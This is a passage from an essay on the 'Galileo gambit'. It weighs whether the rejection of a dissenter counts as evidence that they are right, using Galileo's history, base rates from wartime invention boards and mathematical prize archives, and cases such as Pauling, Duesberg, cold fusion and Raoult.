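David Gorski, the surgeon who later discussed Lykoudis, criticized the gambit in March 2005 in *The Galileo Gambit*, written under his pen name, Orac. He wrote that "some call it the Galileo gambit", so the phrase was already in use. He was criticizing sellers of alternative medicine, and his preferred answer was the writer Michael Shermer's line "heresy does not equal correctness". In Scientific American's *How Galileo Battled the Science Deniers of His Time*, from 2020, the astrophysicist Mario Livio says Galileo "was right because he was right", not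 because he stood alone. Alain Cuniot, a French critic of astrology, had made the same point decades earlier.

These replies defeat the strong form, since a single clown whom people laugh at is enough to show that mockery does not guarantee genius. The weak form is a claim about proportions, which one example cannot settle. Livio does address the weak form when he adds that people who speak against the mainstream are wrong most of the time, but he gives no figures.

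The gambit can also put pressure on experts. In 1988 the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste reported that a solution of antibodies still set off a reaction in blood cells after so many dilutions that no antibody molecules could be left. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, published the paper on 30 June despite unfavourable reviews, on condition that a team could inspect the laboratory afterwards. When the team hid from the researchers which tubes contained which dilution in July, the effect disappeared. Doury thinks Maddox published because he was afraid of looking like one of Galileo's inquisitors. Maddox wrote that he should have been more cautious when Benveniste telephoned to protest that *Nature* was about to suppress one of the century's greatest discoveries. He could have sent the team before publishing, which would have given Benveniste a fair hearing and avoided the uproar.

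### Heather Heying's three questions

In May 2021 the evolutionary biologist Heather Heying used the Galileo comparison in *What If We're Wrong*, an essay about COVID-19 in Areo. She begins with ideas that were once unacceptable, such as that the Earth is not the centre of everything and that continents move. She then asks "what if" about three newer ideas: that the virus leaked from a laboratory, that mRNA vaccines have long-term effects, and that ivermectin, a drug against parasites, safely prevents and treats COVID-19.

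Most of the essay uses only the modest form. Heying concedes that for every Pasteur there must be thousands of people whose ideas failed. Her main target is a YouTube policy that banned medical claims contradicting local health authorities or the WHO, and she says the policy would be wrong even if ivermectin turned out to be little help. She also gives a good example of official error, when the US Surgeon General told the public in February 2020 that masks did not protect them and later reversed the advice.

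But Heying also writes that there is "abundant evidence" that ivermectin works. That is an ordinary medical claim that needed good trials, and a comparison with Galileo could not replace them. Large randomised trials later found that the drug did not keep patients out of hospital, while the origin of the virus is still in dispute. Heying's three questions had little in common except that people had met hostility for asking them, so a comparison based on that hostility could not show which of them should be answered yes.

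Browne and Kavanagh, two psychologists who host a podcast about online gurus, replied that Heying was much less tentative elsewhere. On her podcast with her husband, Bret Weinstein, she said he put the chance of a laboratory origin above 95%. The couple also compared vaccination to Russian roulette. If that account is fair, the question "what if we're wrong?" understated how confident they were.

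They advise readers that a month of searching online cannot replace a career in virology. They say someone without that training should consider how many experts hold each view, whether the dissenter has relevant expertise, and how the dissenter's earlier claims turned out. In their view, Heying and Weinstein fail on both expertise and track record. This is a sensible way to decide what to believe and usually gives the right answer, but it can fail. In 1912 it would have counted against Wegener, a meteorologist. It also doesn't settle Heying's other question, because YouTube can be wrong to delete a claim even if the claim is probably false.

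### What happened to Galileo

Morris argues in *COVID Contrarians Get Galileo Backwards* that scientific revolutions require expertise. Galileo had considerable expertise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galileo Galilei* (2005), he left university without a degree but taught mathematics at Pisa from 1589 and held the chair at Padua from 1592. In 1610, after his first discoveries with the telescope, he became chief mathematician and philosopher to the Grand Duke of Tuscany. The Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed those discoveries and gave him a banquet in 1611.

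Galileo's telescope observations showed that Venus circles the Sun. This contradicted the ancient system of Ptolemy, in which everything circles the Earth, but it did not show that the Earth moves. In 1588 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth, and Galileo's observations fitted this system as well as they fitted Copernicus's. *Galileo, Ignoramus*, a polemic from 2021, complains that Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632 compares Copernicus's system with Ptolemy's but leaves out Brahe's.

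Brahe and his followers also had strong evidence against Copernicus. If the Earth travels round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, an effect called parallax, but nobody could detect it. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to show. But stars seemed to have a measurable width, and the further away they were, the larger they had to be to look that wide. Danielson and Graney (2014), in *The Case against Copernicus*, explain that by Brahe's calculation, stars at such distances would be about as wide as the Earth's orbit. Brahe thought this absurd. One Copernican answered that giant stars were fitting for an infinite God, and Kepler, according to *Of Mites and Men* (2018), argued that the speeds needed in an Earth-centred universe were harder to believe than the sizes.

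The widths were an illusion caused by light spreading as it passes through an eye or a telescope. Astronomers had no full explanation of this until the nineteenth century, and no convincing measurement of parallax until 1838. Most had accepted a moving Earth long before then, so they did not treat the problem as fatal. The historian Rienk Vermij says in Scientific American's *Galileo backed Copernicus despite data* that it is not evident why the star-size argument should have been decisive. The argument was still a good reason to doubt that the Earth moved in Galileo's lifetime.

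Galileo's own proof of the Earth's motion was wrong. It fills only the last of the *Dialogue*'s four days, not most of the book as Trefil says. Galileo argued that the Earth's daily spin and yearly journey add together on one side of the globe and oppose each other on the far side, making the seas slosh in their basins. This would produce one high tide a day at a fixed hour, but most coasts have two, which come later each day in step with the Moon. Galileo explained the second tide as water swinging back like a pendulum, and dismissed the Moon's influence as occult nonsense. Graney notes in *The Naked Eye Stars as Data Supporting Galileo's Copernican Views* (2008) that opponents of Copernicus recognised the flaw. Galileo was better at answering objections to the Earth's motion, showing that a ball dropped from a tower would land at its foot whether or not the Earth was turning.

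The Church's role is harder to separate from the science than the legend suggests. In January 1616 Francesco Ingoli, a clergyman, sent Galileo an essay based mainly on Brahe's arguments and asked him to answer the weightier mathematical and physical arguments. A month later, advisers to the Inquisition called the Copernican theory "foolish and absurd in philosophy" as well as heretical. Graney (2012), in *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo*, thinks the essay was probably the basis for their verdict, and that the condemnation was therefore partly scientific. Even if he is right, the astronomers' doubts do not excuse how the Church used them. It suspended Copernicus's book until censors had corrected it, and in 1633 it convicted Galileo of "vehement suspicion of heresy" and confined him to his house for life.

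Galileo met two kinds of rejection. The astronomers' objections were real evidence against him, although they turned out to be misleading. The Inquisition's sentence of 1633 had no bearing on whether the Earth moves, yet that is the rejection a modern dissenter invokes when he compares himself to Galileo on trial.

### The opposite mistake

Some sceptics reverse the gambit with equally bad logic, arguing that a person who complains of suppression is a crank because cranks complain of suppression. According to a wiki entry quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *Galileo, Therefore I'm Right*, being suppressed "is not correlated to being right", and if so, it is not correlated with being wrong either.

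Cranks may complain about rejection somewhat more often than people who are right, but people who are right complain too, as Lawrence Morley did about his sea-floor paper. Once we know that someone's idea was rejected, their complaint therefore gives us little further help in judging whether they are right.

The mistake does more damage when it becomes a rule. YouTube's policy made contradicting the WHO a reason to remove a video. In March 2020 the WHO was telling the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, so the rule would then have applied to the aerosol scientists who correctly said it was. Sandro Galea, a dean of public health, says in WashU's *Ideas Matter* that some scientific voices during the pandemic neglected evidence in favour of "dogma, certainty, and groupthink". Sagan would probably have recognised the problem. In the longer passage given by Quotewise, he warns just before mentioning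 Bozo that the truth is hidden where sceptical discussion is suppressed.

### When suppression is evidence

A complaint of suppression can count as evidence only if it is true, and many are only complaints about disagreement. If referees read a paper and explain what is wrong with it, they have not suppressed it. Finocchiaro considers criticism from scientific peers legitimate and even necessary, and contrasts it with interference by officials who have power but little knowledge of the subject.

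Political interference can make a scientific consensus unreliable, as it did in Soviet biology. Trofim Lysenko's theories, which put environment above heredity, suited Marxist ideology and won official backing. The authorities imprisoned several of his scientific opponents, and the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov died in prison in 1943. After that, few Soviet biologists defended genetics, but their silence was almost worthless as evidence against it. Vavilov's persecution did not make him right either, so anyone who wanted to know about heredity had to look at the experiments or ask biologists abroad, who could contradict Lysenko safely.

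Suppression counts directly in a claim's favour when the people responsible have seen the evidence and would gain by hiding bad news. Suppose a company tests its own drug and withholds the results. The results were probably poor, because the company would have been glad to publish good ones. A critic who produces the memo ordering staff to withhold them therefore has evidence against the drug, unlike one who only asserts that the company must be hiding something.

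## How many dissenters turn out to be wrong?

Wegener, Semmelweis, Marshall and Warren, Chladni, Bretz, the aerosol scientists and Nick Brown are seven cases of successful dissent. These cases are not enough to calculate how often dissenters are right, because a list of successes doesn't include how many tried. If 70 people or teams had made comparable challenges, one in ten would have been right, but if 70,000 had, it would be one in 10,000.

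Hardly anyone records how many dissenters turn out to be wrong. Journals don't publish the papers they reject, professors throw away letters from strangers, and historians have little reason to write about a theory that went nowhere. De Morgan's survey of eccentric books comes closer, but his sample was skewed towards failures. Estimating a base rate requires an institution that took ideas from everybody, counted them, and noted how many were any good. Governments at war have set up such institutions, and a few mathematicians have kept similar records.

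### 110,000 ideas for the US Navy

In July 1915 the US Navy Secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Thomas Edison to head a board that would assess technical ideas from the public. Engineering and scientific societies chose the other members, and the Naval Consulting Board first met that October. After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, letters poured in, about 600 on one day. Junior examiners passed anything with the slightest merit to senior examiners, who sent the best ideas to committees of experts. A committee could ask for money to run a test.

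The board and the Navy Department received about 110,000 ideas. About 110 were good enough for the committees, and one went into production. The National Park Service's *Thomas Edison and Military Preparedness* gives the total as 11,000, which is too low, because the board indexed some 30,000 of the ideas by subject. The board kept no statistics on how many ideas deserved to reach a committee, but estimated that it was no more than one in a thousand, so somebody may have calculated the 110 from that estimate.

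The one success was the Ruggles orientator, which W. Guy Ruggles brought to the board in January 1918 after failing to convince many other people. A trainee pilot sat in a cockpit seat inside three nested rings, and electric motors turned the rings as he moved the controls, so he could get used to spinning and diving before he left the ground. The board started work on the machine at once, but it was not ready for inspection until July, four months before the war ended.

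Other promising ideas were still in development when the fighting stopped. One inventor proposed steel plates that a ship would tow alongside to set off torpedoes at a safe distance. A full-sized plate did well in tests, but the board had not carried out the larger trials by then. The figure of one in 110,000 therefore measures what the Navy managed to build in 19 months of war and understates how many ideas had some value.

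According to the National Park Service, the board members' own research mattered more than the public's ideas. Frank Sprague, for example, developed depth charges. The members probably did better than the public, since they knew far more engineering and could ask naval officers what the Navy needed. But this is another list of successes, with no count of the members' failed ideas.

### Why most of the ideas failed

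The board's staff analysed samples of the letters. About 75% were amateur attempts to solve a problem by thought alone, with only some of the facts. The other 25% seemed to come from people who understood their subject, but most of these letters still had nothing the Navy could use, because the ideas were old or no better than existing equipment (16% of all letters) or were impracticable (7%). Only about 1% of the letters seemed to come from people who were mentally ill, so mental illness explains very little of the failure.

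Ignorance explains much more. Three-quarters of the people who wrote about aeroplanes did not know the principles of aerodynamics, and probably no more than 2% had any flying experience. Others proposed magnets that would have had to work at impossible distances. One elderly man suggested covering ships with springs, cork and rubber so that torpedoes would bounce off.

Many writers also sent in the same ideas. After newspapers reported that a submarine had sunk a merchant ship, the examiners learned to expect more proposals for nets and plates within days. The 110,000 letters therefore contained far fewer different ideas, and if most of the repeats were bad, the success rate per idea was higher than the rate per letter.

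The board reduced the number of worthless suggestions, and slightly raised the average quality, by sending out bulletins that explained the problems of submarine warfare and aeroplane design. Many inventors who came to the office laughed and gave up their idea once an examiner explained the problem. A crank would not have done that, so many of the people behind these failures were just badly informed.

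### What other governments counted

The US Army's inventions section reportedly received 25,000 ideas, of which 25 had some value. That is again one in a thousand, though the numbers are so round that they are probably another estimate. Britain's inventions board had received about 53,000 proposals by July 1918, but there are no figures for how many it adopted.

French officials kept more exact figures. Between August 1914 and November 1918, a government commission examined 44,976 proposals and retained 1,958 (4.35%). From November 1915, it passed 35,313 proposals to a new inventions office, where specialists worked out 781 (2.2%) in enough detail for immediate use.

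France's 4.35% is more than 40 times the American rate, but French inventors were probably not 40 times better. They may have been better informed, because France had long kept a large army and its own arms factories. The two bodies also used different standards. The French commission could keep proposals that merely deserved study, because it had somewhere to send them for experiments. The American board had no laboratory, and its examiners already had more good ideas of their own than time to develop them.

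The United States created a similar body, the National Inventors Council, during the Second World War. TIME reported that it had already examined 29,300 inventions, including a bomb filled with skunk musk and a harness for seals to tow torpedoes. The Army and Navy had accepted some of the others, but those were secret, so the magazine could describe only the rest. This is the reverse of survivorship bias, and it makes a list of absurd failures as unsuitable for estimating a base rate as a list of triumphs.

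### Counts from mathematics

In mathematics the standard is the same everywhere, because a proof is either valid or invalid. In 1908 the Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced the Wolfskehl Prize of 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat had claimed in the margin of a book to have a proof, but nobody ever found it.

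Times Higher Education says that over 620 people claimed to have a proof within a year. Schubring (2017), in *Conflitos entre matemáticos profissionais e amadores*, uses the academy's archive to correct this. The academy received 621 letters in the first year, but some were inquiries about the prize and only about 100 were attempted proofs. Another 70 attempts arrived the following year and 63 in 1910. The usual total of 5,000 is an estimate, because the academy kept no inventory. The academy accepted only printed work, partly to keep amateurs out, but amateurs printed their own booklets or published in insurance newspapers.

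A German journal, *Archiv der Mathematik und Physik*, reviewed 111 of the attempts between 1909 and 1911. Albert Fleck, a Berlin physician who had also studied mathematics, wrote 97 of the reviews. Lipke (1912), in *Shorter Notices*, found that none of the attempts had succeeded or brought a proof any closer. The people who made them included engineers, judges, pharmacists and cabinet ministers. Lipke complained that they had not bothered to find out what earlier mathematicians had done, which was also the main failing of the people who wrote to the Navy.

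A professional, Princeton professor Andrew Wiles, won the prize in 1997. If the estimate of 5,000 is about right, the success rate was about one in 5,000. The competition also paid Arthur Wieferich 1,000 marks in 1909 for proving a limited result.

Fermat's theorem was an open problem, but angle trisectors contradict an established result. They believe they can divide any angle into three equal parts using only a straightedge and compass, which Pierre Wantzel proved impossible in 1837. *Co dělat, když se objeví třetič* (Dudley, 1985), the Czech translation of an article by the American mathematician Underwood Dudley, describes a collection of almost 200 such constructions. A news item from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) gives the collection's size as over 200.

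Every angle trisection in Dudley's collection is wrong, and so is any he has not seen, because Wantzel proved that no method using only a straightedge and compass can trisect every angle. Some come close enough to fool the eye. A university president published one in 1933 that would give 20.27° as a third of 60°. Another man spent 12,000 hours on the problem over 40 years. The collection shows how long people will keep trying after a proof that they can't succeed.

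The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of papers on P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The list had 43 papers in November 2008 (Schneier, *P = NP?*, 2008) and 116 at its last update in September 2016 (*Our Thoughts on P=NP*, 2020). Woeginger says on *The P-versus-NP page* that experts have accepted only one, by Mihalis Yannakakis, and that it only rules out one way of attacking the question. None of the 116 settled the question, which is still open. Some say that P equals NP and others that it does not, so all those on one side must be wrong.

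Most of these claims are easy to refute, but CWI's *Decades-old P=NP 'proof' finally refuted* describes one from 1986 that took decades to refute. The people on Woeginger's list are also not clearly dissenters. In a survey of 100 leading researchers that CWI cites, 61 expected a proof that P does not equal NP, nine expected the opposite, and 30 gave no definite answer. A paper claiming that P equals NP therefore contradicts the majority view, but not a consensus.

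### What reading bad ideas does to the reader

All these counts except the mathematical ones depend on examiners recognising good ideas. The Naval Consulting Board's official historian noticed that everyone who examined inventions, civilians included, soon became negative about them. He could not tell whether most people dislike big changes or whether seeing so much poor material had made the examiners pessimistic. He suggested that some staff should only grade ideas, so that the people who handled the best ones would still expect to find something good.

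At first the board told inventors why it had turned them down, but so many wrote back to argue that it stopped giving reasons.

Prussian officials also eventually stopped having mathematicians check most attempts to square the circle. The problem is to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. From 1828 August Crelle, who had founded a leading mathematical journal, read the attempts sent to the education ministry and explained the mistakes to their authors. He pointed out in 1841 that nobody had proved the task impossible, so he could not reject an attempt unread. His successor, Ernst Kummer, sent short replies. After 1858 officials usually filed the attempts or sent them back without asking a mathematician. Ferdinand Lindemann proved the construction impossible in 1882, and the ministry later began asking the police whether authors were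 insane. In 1887 the police replied that they knew nothing against one of them, a retired mason.

Ignoring attempts to square the circle was reasonable once Lindemann had proved it impossible. But Schubring records that the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped reading them in 1775, more than a century before the proof. The Academy missed no valid solution, although it could not have known that at the time.

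Readers of claimed proofs about P and NP have grown tired too. In *Debunking Proofs* (2009), a complexity theorist says they no longer even visit the websites where people post them, because debunking proofs is not worth most experts' time. That may well be sensible, but a base rate that comes from tired readers measures how often they liked an idea, and good ideas may be more common than that.

### From a base rate to a probability

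Suppose examiners discover a sign that appears in half of all good ideas but only one in a hundred of the others. Its likelihood ratio is 50, which is strong evidence. If the examiners receive 100,000 ideas and one in 1,000 is good, as the American board estimated, the sign will appear in 50 of the 100 good ideas and 999 of the 99,900 others. An idea with the sign therefore has a 50 in 1,049 chance of being good, or about 5%.

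The calculation is quicker with odds. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 50 gives 50 to 999, or about 5%, as before. At France's base rate of 4.35%, the same sign raises the chance to about 70%.

| Base rate | Share of ideas | Chance after evidence with a ratio of 50 | Ratio needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, put into production | 1 in 110,000 | 0.05% | about 110,000 |
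| US Navy, worth a committee's time | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 999 |
| France, ready for immediate use | 2.2% | 53% | 44 |
| France, retained | 4.35% | 70% | 22 |

The 5% is the chance that an idea deserves a committee's time, and the 70% is the chance that a commission would keep it. Neither is the chance that the idea works, so readers should check what counted as success before using a base rate.

The American rate would also be too low if tired examiners missed good ideas. If they missed nine out of every ten, the true base rate would be about one in 100, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise the chance to 34%, so the idea would still probably fail. The same evidence would leave the trisectors' chance at zero, because their base rate is zero.

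Counting the same evidence twice makes the calculation wrong. Suppose that having a working model multiplies the odds that an idea is good by ten, and so does having a table of measurements. If the two were independent, having both would multiply the odds by 100, raising a chance of one in 1,000 to 9%. But if everyone with a working model also has measurements from it, and nobody else does, the table adds nothing and the chance is only 1%. Signs of a careful dissenter often occur together, so treating them as independent can make a weak case look strong.

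### Choosing the comparison group

The share of dissenters who turn out to be wrong depends on which dissenters are counted. Those who compare themselves with Galileo and Wegener count only people who turned out to be right, which assumes the conclusion they want to prove. A fair comparison includes everyone who looked similar before anyone knew who was right.

A narrower group usually gives a better starting estimate, provided somebody has counted it. About 13.6% of the people who wrote to the Navy seemed to have done experiments, or roughly 15,000 of the 110,000. If all 110 of the good ideas came from these experimenters, about one in 136 of them had a good idea, which is the highest the rate could be. Someone who starts from one in 136 has already counted the experiments in the inventor's favour and can't count them again.

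Wartime inventors are only a rough stand-in for scientific dissenters. The Navy wanted new devices, and most inventors did not have to overturn a consensus, which suggests that dissenters succeed less often. On the other hand, an inventor could write to the Navy in a few minutes without knowing anything about ships, while some dissenters spend years studying the field they challenge. But James Smith also spent years on his value of pi, so effort alone does not put someone in a group with a higher success rate.

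A high success rate can also come from counting solved problems rather than successful attempts. InnoCentive's 30%, for example, is the share of posted problems that at least one person solved. If 100 people try a problem and one succeeds, it counts as solved even though the other 99 failed.

The choice of comparison group can decide a historical argument. Fano and Macchia's figure of 81% for continental drift depended on a starting probability of 5%. If they had started from the American board's one in 1,000, the same evidence would have raised the probability to only 7.5%, and they could not have called it irrational to reject the theory. Their 5% is easier to defend for a trained scientist like Wegener, but it is still a guess, because nobody has counted how many scientists like him proposed a new theory in someone else's field and were wrong.

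## What do dissenters with strong credentials look like when they are wrong?

Linus Pauling, Peter Duesberg, Martin Fleischmann, Stanley Pons and Didier Raoult were all accomplished scientists, yet each defended a claim that failed when others tested it. Their reputations brought them publicity, research money and, in some cases, the attention of governments. By contrast, most of the people who sent useless ideas to the US Navy knew little about ships or aeroplanes.

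### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on chemical bonds, and later the Peace Prize. In the 1970s he and a Scottish surgeon, Ewan Cameron, claimed that large doses of vitamin C prolong the lives of people with advanced cancer. Cameron and Pauling (1976), in *Supplemental Ascorbate in the Supportive Treatment of Cancer*, compared 100 dying patients who took about 10 grams a day with 1,000 others from hospital records, matched for age, sex and type of cancer. The vitamin C patients lived an average of a little over 200 days after doctors judged them untreatable, and the others about 50.

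The doctor who picked the comparison patients did not know how long the treated ones had lived, which was a sensible precaution. But nobody had assigned the vitamin at random, and survival was not measured from the same point for everyone. It was counted for treated patients from when at least two doctors agreed that conventional treatment could do no more, but for some of the others from their final admission for terminal care, which was bound to be close to death. That alone could have produced part of the difference in survival.

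Pauling had been asking the US National Cancer Institute for a randomised trial since 1973. The Mayo Clinic eventually ran one, which Creagan, Moertel and colleagues reported in *Failure of high-dose vitamin C (ascorbic acid) therapy to benefit patients* (1979). Sixty patients took vitamin C and 63 took a placebo. Median survival was about seven weeks, and the two groups' survival curves nearly coincided.

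Pauling replied that most of these patients had already had chemotherapy, which damages the immune system that vitamin C was supposed to strengthen. He had already warned Charles Moertel, who ran the trial, about this problem in a letter of August 1978, quoted in the Linus Pauling Institute's press release *Linus Pauling Rebuts New Mayo Study on Vitamin C* (1979). The Mayo Clinic then tested 100 patients with advanced bowel cancer who had never had chemotherapy. Vitamin C did not help them live longer or delay the growth of their cancer, according to *High-dose vitamin C versus placebo in the treatment of patients* (1985).

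Pauling called the second paper fraudulent. In a letter quoted by Richards (1991), he told the journal's editor that continued silence would implicate the editor in a "conspiracy to suppress the truth". Pauling had some reason to be annoyed, since Moertel had promised him an advance copy and reporters got theirs three days before he did. The Mayo doctors had also given vitamin C only by mouth, while Cameron usually began with infusions into a vein. But Pauling had said which flaw spoiled the first trial, and when a trial without that flaw also found no benefit, he accused the researchers of dishonesty.

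Vitamin C infusions may help some cancer patients after all. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Intravenous Vitamin C (PDQ®)*, infusions can raise the level of vitamin C in the blood more than 60 times as high as pills can. In *A Randomized Trial of Pharmacological Ascorbate, Gemcitabine, and nab-Paclitaxel*, Bodeker, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave patients with advanced pancreatic cancer 75-gram infusions three times a week alongside chemotherapy. These patients survived for 16 months, compared with 8.3 months for those on chemotherapy alone. The trial treated only 34 people, and another 2024 trial, of 47 men with prostate cancer, found no benefit from adding infusions to chemotherapy. If the pancreatic result holds up, Pauling was partly right, but he had recommended far smaller doses, mostly by mouth, and expected chemotherapy to weaken the effect.

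### Peter Duesberg and HIV

In 1970 Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, helped identify the first known cancer-causing gene, in a virus that infects chickens. The US National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1986. A year later he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that HIV does not cause AIDS. He called the virus "a pussycat" (Gulf Today, *Farewell to Duesberg, a godfather of scientific disinformation*, 2026) and blamed AIDS on recreational drugs, malnutrition and AZT, an early drug against HIV.

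Duesberg's argument relied on gaps in other people's work. A *New York Times* obituary, reposted as Adamfoxie's *Pioneered Work on AIDS, Shock His Peers* (2026), quotes a virologist who says Duesberg was right that scientists did not yet fully understand how HIV caused disease. Duesberg also said that HIV did not satisfy Koch's postulates, the traditional rules for showing that a microbe causes a disease.

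Later evidence filled both gaps. Researchers found that HIV slowly destroys the CD4 cells that the immune system depends on. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* describes how animal experiments and accidental infections of laboratory workers appeared to satisfy Koch's postulates. Contaminated clotting products had also infected some British haemophiliacs and not others, which allowed researchers to compare the two groups. By the early 1990s, the death rate among those with severe haemophilia was about ten times as high in the infected group. Combinations of drugs that attack HIV then kept AIDS patients alive, which makes no sense if the virus is harmless. Duesberg never changed his mind. He died in January 2026.

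### Duesberg compared with Marshall

In 1987 anyone choosing between Duesberg and Barry Marshall by credentials would have chosen Duesberg. He was a member of the National Academy and an expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Marshall had been a trainee when he began studying stomach bacteria. Both men disputed the accepted cause of a disease, criticised the standard drug for it and met hostility from specialists.

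Duesberg's reasoning was closer to that of Marshall's critics than to Marshall's own. He pointed out that people with HIV can stay well for years, much as the critics had pointed out that most people who carry the stomach bacteria never get an ulcer. Both facts are true, but neither shows that the microbe is harmless, since an infection can cause disease slowly or in only some of the people who have it.

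Marshall also had new evidence, bacteria that other laboratories could look for, while Duesberg mainly reinterpreted other people's findings. Marshall admitted what he had not yet proved and ran a trial that could have proved him wrong. Duesberg was much more certain, although he had run no comparable experiment.

David Gorski argues in Science-Based Medicine that when a surprising result first appears, it is usually impossible to tell whether it will overturn a consensus. That was roughly true of Marshall and Duesberg in 1987, when Marshall's trial was unpublished and nobody could fully explain how HIV worked. Within about seven years, other groups had confirmed Marshall's result, and the evidence against Duesberg had grown much stronger.

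### Fleischmann and Pons on cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Both were electrochemists, and Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society. They had passed an electric current through heavy water so that its deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, soaked into a palladium rod. They reported more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could produce.

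Ordinary deuterium fusion would have given off nearly a trillion neutrons a second for every watt of heat, enough to endanger anyone in the room. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 a second and suggested that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process.

Laboratories around the world tried the experiment within weeks. Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim when it found that its detector was reacting to heat. On 1 May a Caltech team told a physics meeting in Baltimore that it had found neither neutrons nor extra heat. MIT and Harwell, a British nuclear laboratory that had Fleischmann's advice, also failed to reproduce the results. In November a US Department of Energy panel concluded that the evidence was not convincing.

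Fleischmann and Pons said that other laboratories had failed to reproduce their cold fusion results because they had used the wrong palladium or had not run their cells for long enough. That was possible at first, because some real effects are hard to reproduce. But they carried on for years, later at a laboratory in France with Japanese funding, and never found a procedure that others could rely on. Their neutron measurements, which were outside their field, were among the weakest parts of their case.

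### Didier Raoult and hydroxychloroquine

Didier Raoult, a microbiologist known for his work on giant viruses, ran an infectious disease institute in Marseille. In March 2020 his team published *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19*, which reported that hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, helped clear the coronavirus. After six days, tests no longer found the virus in 14 of 20 treated patients, compared with two of 16 others.

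The French hydroxychloroquine team did not assign the drug at random, and patients and doctors knew who was getting it. The team started with 26 treated patients but left six out of the analysis because they stopped treatment early, including three who went into intensive care and one who died. The journal's owners asked the epidemiologist Frits Rosendaal to review the paper, and he found "gross methodological shortcomings", according to Retraction Watch's *French hydroxychloroquine study has “major methodological shortcomings” and is “fully irresponsible”* (2020).

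Large randomised trials soon found no clear benefit from hydroxychloroquine. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, 27% of the 1,561 hospital patients assigned the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of the 3,155 who received usual care. Supporters objected that the trial used high doses and treated people too late. But Raoult's first patients had been in hospital too, and trials in people with milder illness also found no clear benefit.

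Raoult had argued that doctors in an epidemic should think like doctors, not methodologists, and he kept defending the drug. The publisher retracted the paper in December 2024, partly because it could not confirm that the team had ethical approval before enrolling patients. According to *Controversial COVID study that promoted unproven treatment retracted after four-year saga*, a news report reposted on Seenthis, three co-authors had asked to have their names removed from the paper, but five others opposed the retraction.

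### Immanuel Velikovsky's correct predictions

Velikovsky was an outsider to astronomy, but his supporters could point to predictions that came true. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), he claimed that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, and that Venus passed close to the Earth about 3,500 years ago and caused the disasters described in Exodus. He based this mostly on similar stories of catastrophe from different ancient peoples.

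Immanuel Velikovsky said that Venus would be hot because it was young, and in 1953 he suggested that Jupiter gives off radio noise. Astronomers detected radio noise from Jupiter in 1955, and soon afterwards found that Venus is far hotter than most of them had expected. In 1962 the physicist Valentin Bargmann and the astronomer Lloyd Motz wrote to *Science* that Velikovsky deserved credit for these predictions, although they disagreed with his theory. His followers treated the results as vindication.

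Velikovsky deserves some credit for his predictions, but they are weak evidence that planets nearly collided. The astronomer Rupert Wildt had already argued in 1940 that carbon dioxide would trap heat on Venus, which is the explanation astronomers now accept. Velikovsky gave no temperature, so almost any high figure would have counted as a success. He also wrongly expected Venus to be cooling and its clouds to contain hydrocarbons. The clouds are mostly sulphuric acid.

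### Velikovsky compared with Wegener

Velikovsky and Alfred Wegener both worked outside their own fields and built sweeping theories from published work. They noticed striking similarities between distant places but could not identify a convincing force to move the large objects in their theories. Specialists treated Velikovsky worse. Astronomers threatened to boycott textbooks from his publisher, Macmillan, which gave up *Worlds in Collision* even though it was a bestseller.

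Geologists could check Wegener's evidence by examining the rocks, as Alexander du Toit did. The myths Velikovsky used as evidence are much harder to check. People in different countries can tell stories about floods or fire from the sky without having seen the same event, and Velikovsky had to move parts of Egyptian history by centuries to make his dates agree.

The physical objections were also stronger in Velikovsky's case. Geologists were still arguing about whether rock deep in the Earth could flow, whereas astronomers had tested the laws of planetary motion very precisely. A planet thrown out by Jupiter should have a stretched orbit, but the orbit of Venus is almost a circle. Velikovsky suggested that electric and magnetic forces had changed it, but he did not calculate how.

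Wegener had some relevant training, won over several respected geologists, made a numerical prediction and gave up a claim that had failed. Velikovsky had almost no support among astronomers, and he kept his main story when physics contradicted it. All these differences were visible before anyone mapped the magnetic stripes on the sea floor.

### Why past success can mislead

Past success is some evidence of good judgment, especially on similar questions. But suppose a chemist has ten daring ideas and three are right. Those three might make the chemist famous, yet on that record the next daring idea would still have a 70% chance of being wrong. People who remember only the successes will expect too much of the next idea, and so may the chemist.

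Colleagues can encourage a dissenter's confidence. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Pauling Honored by Scientists at Caltech Event* quoted a fellow chemist who said of Pauling's ideas, "it's audacious but never call it crazy". Duesberg had a similar reputation as a critic. In 1984 Robert Gallo, one of the scientists who linked HIV to AIDS, praised him for making others reexamine conclusions they had taken for granted. Someone whose doubts have often been right has good reason to trust them, but may also stop noticing when the evidence has resolved them.

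Dissenters with strong credentials can be wrong even in their own field. Crystal structure was one of Pauling's specialities. Oregon State University's *The Years Alone* records that from 1985 he argued that quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats, were ordinary crystals that had grown together. He was wrong, and Dan Shechtman, who discovered quasicrystals, won a Nobel Prize in 2011.

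Dissent can also cut scientists off from the people most able to correct them. Other AIDS researchers stopped inviting Duesberg to meetings, while campaigners and journalists kept seeking him out. He told *Newsweek* in 2009 that dissident ideas attract "a lot of crazies", and that you can become one of them without noticing.

### When governments listened

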